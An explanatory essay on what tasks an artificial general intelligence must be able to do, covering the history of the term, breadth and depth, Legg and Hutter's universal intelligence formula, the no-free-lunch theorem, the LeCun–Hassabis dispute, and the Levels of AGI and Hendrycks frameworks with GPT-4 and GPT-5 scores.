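# Which tasks an artificial general intelligence must be able to do

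## What "general" was meant to cover, and how its meaning narrowed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system competent across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. People have long disagreed about how wide that range must be. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed his company had reached AGI, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Neither said which tasks a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

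Every definition of AGI has a required set of tasks that a system must be able to do, or learn to do, to qualify, though usually nobody writes the set down. Two people can agree about all of a system's test results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, for example because only one of them thinks an AGI must be able to load a dishwasher.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and depth is how well it handles each, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator has great depth but almost no breadth, because it does arithmetic better than anyone alive and can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, had breadth but little depth. They would attempt a recipe, a translation or a legal letter, but did all of them badly. Musser uses much the same distinction in *AI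 labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to argue that level of intelligence is a separate dimension from generality.

Some people think AGI has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this seemingly narrow task can respond to an open-ended range of requests. On this view, language models could attempt a wide range of tasks from the start and have since become better at them. He also complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean something far above human level, which he would call artificial superintelligence.

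The usual technical statement of the distinction comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by depth and breadth. Depth is how a system "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and breadth is the range of tasks on which it "reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

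Breadth, so defined, depends on the threshold. If p(t) is a system's performance on task t and θ is the threshold, the system's breadth is the set B(θ) of all tasks for which p(t) is at least θ. Raising θ can only remove tasks from B(θ). The system is an AGI if B(θ) contains every task in R, the set of required tasks. An early chatbot covers many tasks if the threshold is an unskilled adult's performance but hardly any if it is a specialist's, so we can't say how general the chatbot is without specifying a threshold. A definition of AGI has to specify both θ and R.

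Morris and colleagues defined θ carefully. Their "Competent" level means reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming everyone. They left R open, and as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out, the paper does not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research". The word "most" is also a problem, because a system can fail a whole category of tasks and still pass if that category is a small enough share of the list, and its share depends on how finely someone divides the tasks.

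Their scheme also has only two settings for breadth, narrow and general. It labels AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two settings with five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This is better for comparing systems, but it doesn't establish which level should be called AGI.

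### Doing a task and learning to do it

Being able to learn a task is different from already being able to do it. A new employee may be unable to use the company's accounting software on Monday and be fluent in it by Friday. A program may be fluent in that software from the start but unable to learn whatever the company adopts next year. Both can do the job on Friday. Children may show the same split. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that the young are flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners, and that the two traits are in tension.

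A definition can therefore require that a system do the tasks in its required set, or only that it be able to learn them. If the system must do the tasks, somebody has to list and test them, whereas a definition based on learning can include tasks that nobody has invented yet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that any definition based on learning or adapting already implies a measure, which is how fast a system adapts to a new task.

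*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both kinds of definition. A list of tasks can never be complete, and a large enough bundle of narrow skills can come close to satisfying it without being what anyone meant by general intelligence. Learning definitions have a subtler weakness, which comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which today's models learn from an enormous body of text and other data. If that data is broad enough, it will contain something close to almost any task a tester thinks up, so the model appears to learn the task on the spot when it is drawing on a similar example from pretraining.

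The same score can come from two different abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects on these grounds to giving models the bar exam and other tests meant for people, since a good mark does not separate flexible ability from the repetition of training data. Keeping the test questions private is a partial remedy. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for this, along with outside auditors, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind framework. Private questions stop a model from seeing the test itself during training, but it may still have seen many similar questions, and with training sets as large as they are now, it is hard to know how to rule that out.

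### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races. Gubrud feared a war machine that could run itself. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. His examples are organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

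Gubrud's definition requires a wide range of abilities, but only those needed for industrial or military operations. He added that the systems need not be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their application, so a machine that could run mines and armies but couldn't understand humor would qualify. This limit is easy to miss in later accounts. Burnell and colleagues quote his sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it apply to operations of any sort.

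Gubrud wrote of replacing human brains, even in running a mine or flying an aeroplane. The mine's equipment and the aeroplane provide the physical force, but flying still requires the machine to react to its surroundings as they change.

Nobody picked the term up from Gubrud. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense" (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and is now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as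 "2002 or so" and says he heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. The opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought was an odd name for the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the single quantity that many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But Goertzel had doubts about the word from the start. He wrote that no real system would ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that the most one can say is that some are more general than others.

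The book appeared in 2007. Its definition, as Burnell and colleagues give it, covers systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can also learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were made. This is looser than Gubrud's definition because it doesn't mention industry or war, doesn't compare the system with the human brain, and describes the range of tasks only as "a variety". But it is stricter about learning, which it explicitly requires and which Gubrud had touched on only by asking that a system acquire general knowledge.

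The researchers who adopted "AGI" could leave its range vague because they were using it to set themselves apart from others in the field. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who felt AI had narrowed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when projects like Deep Blue drew effort into mastering single games, and who wanted to return to the original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now a professor at the Hertie School in Germany, saw the term as pejorative because people used it to divide researchers into those doing meaningful work and everybody else. She points out that many of the supposedly limited projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. She seems right about that, but a project can be good science without being broad, and the term was meant to distinguish work by its breadth.

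### How the range shrank

The term began as a protest against narrowing, but its own meaning later narrowed. In Mitchell's account, in the same Scientific American article, this happened because machines continued to have difficulty handling objects. That difficulty fits what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Once it was obvious that the difficulty would persist, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, those whose difficulty lies in perceiving, remembering, reasoning or deciding rather than in moving a body. Later it came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

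The last step excludes more than it appears to, because some cognitive tasks are done away from a computer. A nurse who sees from a patient's colour and breathing that something is wrong is doing a cognitive task, and so is a teacher who senses that the class stopped following ten minutes ago. Some of this work can move to a video call, but a definition limited to work done on a networked computer would then cover only the video-call version.

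Recent definitions mostly fit Mitchell's description. Morris and colleagues rated chatbots on a range of non-physical tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, deliberately leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch. The AI evaluation group METR reports in a briefing called *AGI* that the common definition now refers to the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of AI that acts in the material world, names "Physical AGI" as its ultimate goal. The added adjective is perhaps the clearest sign that "AGI" alone no longer covers the physical world.

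The trend has exceptions. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which on its face includes roofing and nursing. Burnell and colleagues, with Morris and Legg again among them, list perception as one of ten faculties a general system should have, and include motor movements in the outputs it should be able to produce.

Mitchell's explanation is harder to confirm than her chronology. She says people stopped requiring physical tasks because they proved difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say they leave them out because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Both explanations could be true, since a principle is easier to adopt when it also removes the hardest part of the work. It is also unclear whether the early definitions required physical tasks at all. The 2007 definition never mentioned bodies,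 and Gubrud's was about replacing brains. Physical tasks were more prominent in informal descriptions of a general machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The change Mitchell describes is probably best understood as written definitions moving away from this informal picture.

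While the range of tasks shrank, the level of skill people expected often grew. METR's version requires expert-level work, including complex projects that last months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a related target, "top human-expert dominating AI", which has to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2007 definition set no human standard. The trend isn't uniform, because Gubrud wanted parity with the brain from the beginning. Still, a newer definition can require fewer kinds of task than an older one but more skill at each.

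### The tasks in dispute

Almost everyone agrees that an artificial general intelligence must be able to do formal tasks, such as proving a theorem or playing chess, where the starting point, permitted steps and test of success are all specified exactly in advance. But these tasks are not enough by themselves. If they were, Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov would have pleased the people who took up the term "AGI", but it alarmed them.

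The disagreement is about six other kinds:

- Perceptual tasks, such as telling by look and smell whether the milk has gone off.
- Embodied tasks, which a system does by sensing and moving in the physical world through a body or robot, such as folding laundry.
- Artistic tasks, such as writing a song for a friend's wedding that the friend will actually like.
- Practical tasks, where the job is to get something done with whatever is at hand, such as getting a family to the airport when the car won't start.
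- Social tasks, such as noticing that a colleague is upset and deciding whether to ask about it.
- Political tasks, where people with conflicting interests have to reach a decision that binds them all, such as getting the residents of an apartment block to agree on who pays for the new roof.

Real problems usually involve more than one of these. To make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a machine has to recognise the coffee maker, which is perceptual, and operate it, which is embodied. If there are no filters, it has to think of a substitute. If the stranger is at home, it should also explain why it is there.

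## Every possible problem, or only the problems people face

One way to avoid arguing over which tasks an artificial general intelligence must be able to do is to require all of them. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist, tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition that would work for any machine or animal and would not depend on human culture or abilities. They condensed a large collection of existing definitions into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula.

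### Every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent wins a dollar each time it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

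An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environments can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
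- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights differ because the set of environments, E, is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

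The weights fall very quickly as K grows. An agent that collects the full reward in one environment with K = 3 and nothing anywhere else scores 2^(−3), or 0.125. If that one environment has K = 10 instead, the score is 2^(−10), or about 0.001. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add a number with about 300 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. A stranger's kitchen, including the stranger, would presumably take far more bits than chess. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, which makes up for some of this, but Legg and Hutter expect the environments with short programs to contribute by far the most to the sum.

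The required set contains everything people do, but any one environment complicated enough to include people gets almost no weight. This produces some odd rankings. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. That seems fair, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

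An agent's score would be hard to measure because no program can calculate K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, has a precise mathematical description, but no computer could run it. Even AIXI would do badly at some things people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents do better on Earth if they start out knowing a good deal about it.

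### The choice of programming language

K(μ) is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a "reference machine", which amounts to choosing a programming language. For many purposes the choice hardly matters. A program in one language will run in another if you put a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator. Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that in sequence prediction, switching languages adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which stop mattering over a long enough sequence.

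However, K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

The effect can also be enormous, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. One of their constructions starts with AIXI set up for some ordinary language, and uses the first action it takes. An environment is defined that gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with this action, and full reward forever to an agent that starts with any other. A new language is then chosen in which this environment has 99% of the weight and all the others share the remaining 1%. Under the new language, this AIXI scores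 at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a similar construction, Leike and Hutter can bring any program, even one that does nothing, very close to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion is a little too strong in practice. The languages in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say they should count as unnatural. Nobody who picked a sensible language would find the do-nothing program near the top. But nobody has managed to define "sensible". One attempt looked for the languages that are easiest to imitate in other languages, and it failed because the calculation never converges. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to choose the standard language.

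This matters because the measure was supposed to remove the need to choose tasks, but choosing the language partly determines which tasks count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects using simplicity to weight those environments.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

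Another objection to requiring an AGI to do everything is that being good at everything is mathematically impossible. People who raise this objection usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two search methods do equally well if you average their results evenly over every possible problem, provided that neither method checks the same place twice.

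An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anna opens the left box and then always opens the right one. Ben thinks coins come in clusters, so he opens the left box and then the middle one if the left held a coin, or the right one if it didn't. If all eight arrangements count equally, each of them finds a coin in the second box half the time. Ben's theory doesn't help him, because for every arrangement in which coins cluster there is another in which they don't. But if someone has put two coins in neighbouring boxes, Ben finds one on his second try every time and Anna only half the time.

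The theorem shows that a method can beat another only by assuming something true about the problems it will meet. It doesn't rule out a broadly capable machine, because nobody faces an even mixture of all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern to find. For example, a grid of 20 black or white squares can look about a million different ways, and the number of rules for sorting those pictures into two piles has more than 300,000 digits. For nearly all of these rules, a learner could only memorise the answer for each picture. If all the rules count equally, the cleverest person does no better on average than someone guessing at random, so hardly anyone can have meant "general" to cover every possible problem equally.

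Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because their weights are uneven. They allow that someone might prove a different limit for agents that a computer can run, but they knew of none.

### Speed of learning over a stated range

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took the theorem to mean that a learner succeeds because of its assumptions, so generality makes sense only over a stated range of tasks. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over such a range. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), its experience, and how far the new situations differ from anything it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same amount of time, the one that ends up better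 at them is more intelligent.

In his view, final skill is a poor guide because developers can write the solution into the program, or supply so much training data that it includes something close to every situation. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The program could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

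Chollet thinks the stated range should be the human one. He doesn't think people are general in any absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of cities on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and helpless in four. He compares the mind with the body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would be useless on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter.

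Chollet concludes that aiming for universal intelligence is "conceptually unsound" and that a human frame of reference is necessary, because the tasks that matter to people are the only ones anyone currently knows how to assess. This is a good reason to measure machines on human tasks, but less clearly a reason to define "general" by them, since a range of tasks could be hard to assess and still belong in the definition. "Human-relevant tasks" is also a very broad category. It could include cooking, consoling a friend and running for office, whereas the puzzles Chollet designed to accompany his definition draw only on basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry.

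### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Most of the exchange is in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

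LeCun's argument runs like this:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves.
3. People think of themselves as general, but this is an illusion.
4. So the concept of general intelligence makes no sense.

Hassabis accepts more of this than his tone suggests:

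1. Any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. The no-free-lunch theorem is right about that.
2. But general intelligence is different from universal intelligence, and LeCun has confused them.
3. A system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, has this kind of reach.
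4. Human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines.
5. So both are general, and brains "extremely" so.

They agree that people are specialised to some extent but disagree about whether this stops people from being general. The answer depends mostly on what "general" means.

LeCun's chess example doesn't really support his second step. Losing to a computer shows that people lack depth at chess, but the game is still within their range, since nearly anyone can learn to play. Chollet's four-dimensional shapes are better evidence, because people can hardly get started with them.

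Hassabis's third step has the opposite problem of including too much. A home computer from the 1980s is also approximately a Turing machine, and with enough extra memory and a few million years it could run any program, including one that tries every possible solution to a problem in turn. Legg and Hutter had already noticed that dealing with a problem "in the very long run might not require much intelligence at all". People admire quick learners for their speed, which an argument about what is possible in principle leaves out.

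His other argument is more persuasive. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post from the same month, develops a similar thought. It distinguishes universality, which is competence at all possible tasks, from generality, the capacity to become competent in new areas. People clearly have some generality. When a problem is too much for their brains, they can often invent a notation or a machine that handles it. For example, many people can calculate the volume of a four-dimensional shape, even though nobody can picture one. Chollet grants that tools and teamwork make people more general, but he thinks the gains are incremental and never amount to universality.

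### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv defend LeCun's side of the dispute and argue that researchers should give up "AGI" as a goal. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, they argue that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

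The blind spots are real, but the fraction is tiny because it counts all possible problems equally, and nearly all of those have no pattern, like the rules for sorting black and white grids. It is therefore weak evidence of how people would do on problems that have some structure and that somebody might want to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues then sort the existing definitions along two axes. One runs from systems that can do tasks straight away to systems that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks, with four options: anything, anything important, anything people can do, and anything important that people can do. They also say that a useful definition must set a feasible goal, be consistent (if it claims to be general, it has to be general), and include a way to measure progress. They find that every well-known definition fails at least one of these conditions.

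| Whose definition | What the system must handle | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of tasks, at human level or above | Not feasible, because it requires performance and not just learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | What a well-educated adult's mind can handle | Not consistent, because human minds are not general |
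| Hassabis | Almost any cognitive task people can do | Not consistent, because it leaves out physical tasks and anything people can't do |
| Chollet | A stated range, in practice the human one | Not consistent, because he admits that people are general only "in a limited sense" |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Not measurable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues' case against feasibility is weaker than the table suggests. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's uneven weights. They also argue that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument would be decisive if the system had to learn every task separately, but one skill can help with many tasks. Someone who learns to read, for example, can then use recipes, contracts and train timetables.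 Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help each other, but reply that unrelated ones can interfere with each other during training. Both happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often.

In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones in practice, and argue that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. They cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which owes much of its success to having been built for that one purpose.

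AlphaFold is good evidence that specialising adds depth. But something still has to learn each new specialty, and it isn't clear whether an SAI is one system that can do this or a collection of specialists that engineers have put together. If it is one system that can learn to beat people at every human task, most people would call it an AGI, and it would meet an unusually demanding standard for one. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies if the definition says "learn" instead of "do", because the theorem is about methods of searching and learning. SAI avoids the theorem by leaving out useless tasks, and a definition based on human abilities can do the same.

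SAI also needs a set of required tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not quite settle on one. Their abstract describes an intelligence that can surpass people at anything "important", while their formal definition covers any task people can do. For tasks beyond human ability, the test is "utility", which they deliberately leave for others to define. This makes the speed of adaptation harder to measure. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and Welsh in a month, and another does the reverse, nobody can say which adapts faster without deciding how much each skill matters.

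The published reaction has been fairly friendly. A column in Machine Learning Times, *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which first ran in Forbes, calls the proposal "a much-needed pivot" away from a hazy and overzealous goal. It is fair to call AGI hazy, but SAI has some of the same haziness.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Something is usually called general because it covers a broad range, even if it doesn't cover everything. A general store doesn't sell aircraft engines, and a general practitioner sends some patients to a surgeon, but both are general compared with a shop that sells only hats or a doctor who treats only knees. The charge of inconsistency rests on the assumption that anything general must cover everything.

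People who work on AGI have mostly treated generality as a matter of degree. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) reports that the field broadly shares his early doubts about total generality, since time and memory are always limited. Chollet also treats general intelligence as a spectrum. If they are right, evidence that people are specialised doesn't show that they aren't general, because being general doesn't require being able to solve every problem.

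Goertzel considered the language models of 2023 narrow. They could handle more subjects than any one person, but he thought they were confined to the kinds of task that already appeared on the internet. Models have improved enormously since then, so his judgment may be out of date. The distinction is still useful, because a system can do a huge number of existing tasks and be poor at learning new ones.

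If generality is a matter of degree, we also need a way to compare degrees. This is easy when one system can do everything another can and more, but much harder when each can do things the other can't, as is usual with people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, criticises the assumption that AI advances along a single line from narrow to human-level to superhuman, since a system can be far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Suppose a machine can prove new theorems but can't calm a frightened child, while a nursery teacher can calm the child but can't prove the theorems. To say which is more general, someone has to decide how much weight to give each task, and neither the length of the shortest program nor the no-free-lunch theorem determines those weights.

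## Definitions limited to cognitive tasks

Most recent definitions of AGI base their tasks on what people can do with their minds. This leaves open which people and which of their abilities count, and how to judge a system that is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others. The best-known frameworks, published in 2023, 2025 and 2026, differ on these questions.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues began their 2023 framework by comparing nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from them:

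1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. An AGI doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Measure both breadth and depth.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical tasks.
4. Count what a system can do in a test, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to grade.
6. Describe stages along the way instead of a single finish line.

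The stages are their levels, which they illustrated with systems from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | A calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | An unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
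| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional (once "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

ChatGPT was rated only "Emerging" because a system's level depends on how well it does most tasks. ChatGPT could write short essays and simple programs as well as a typical skilled adult, but it was much worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

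Under these definitions, a system can be an AGI without being able to do physical tasks. If two systems are equally good at all cognitive tasks and only one can also fold laundry, that one is more general, but both can be AGIs. Morris and colleagues note that robots were lagging behind other kinds of AI, which may or may not justify leaving physical tasks out of the definition. They also allow that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. In that case, a body would be part of how to build an AGI but not part of the definition.

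Learning, however, is required, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything people will want from it. Morris and colleagues also want tests of whether a system can recognize when to ask for help and work out what people are thinking.

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question, which makes them stricter than they look. To be "Competent" at translating Portuguese, a system has to match the median person who can translate Portuguese. Hardly anyone reaches that standard on most tasks, because most people can't translate Portuguese, read an X-ray or tune a piano at all. A "Competent AGI" would therefore have a much wider range of abilities than any individual, although the name suggests someone fairly ordinary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well various definitions could settle claims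 about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It adds that nobody has set up a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

The required share of tasks is unclear too. Morris and colleagues expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people can't do every task either. Yet they also write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this requires the system to do 100% of the tasks people can typically do. They probably had more widespread failures in mind, but a company claiming to have built an AGI and critics disputing the claim could both cite the paper.

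### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and lists the tasks that involves. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts this with "vaguely saying" that an AGI must handle a wide range of tasks.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For over a century, researchers have given many people a wide range of mental tests and looked at which scores correlate. People who are good at rotating a shape in their heads, for example, tend to be good at picturing how a flat pattern folds into a cube. Both skills are less closely linked to vocabulary. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to group the tests by these correlations, and psychologists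 treat each group as the sign of an underlying ability.

The theory arranges the abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, each of which covers several narrow ones. The top layer is the g factor, which spans all of them. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

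Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from it and gave each of them 10% of the total. A score of 100% means that the system is an AGI. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
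| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
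| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These results are now out of date, but in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for these two models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from many other tests, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. A mathematics result like that wouldn't raise the total above GPT-5's, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

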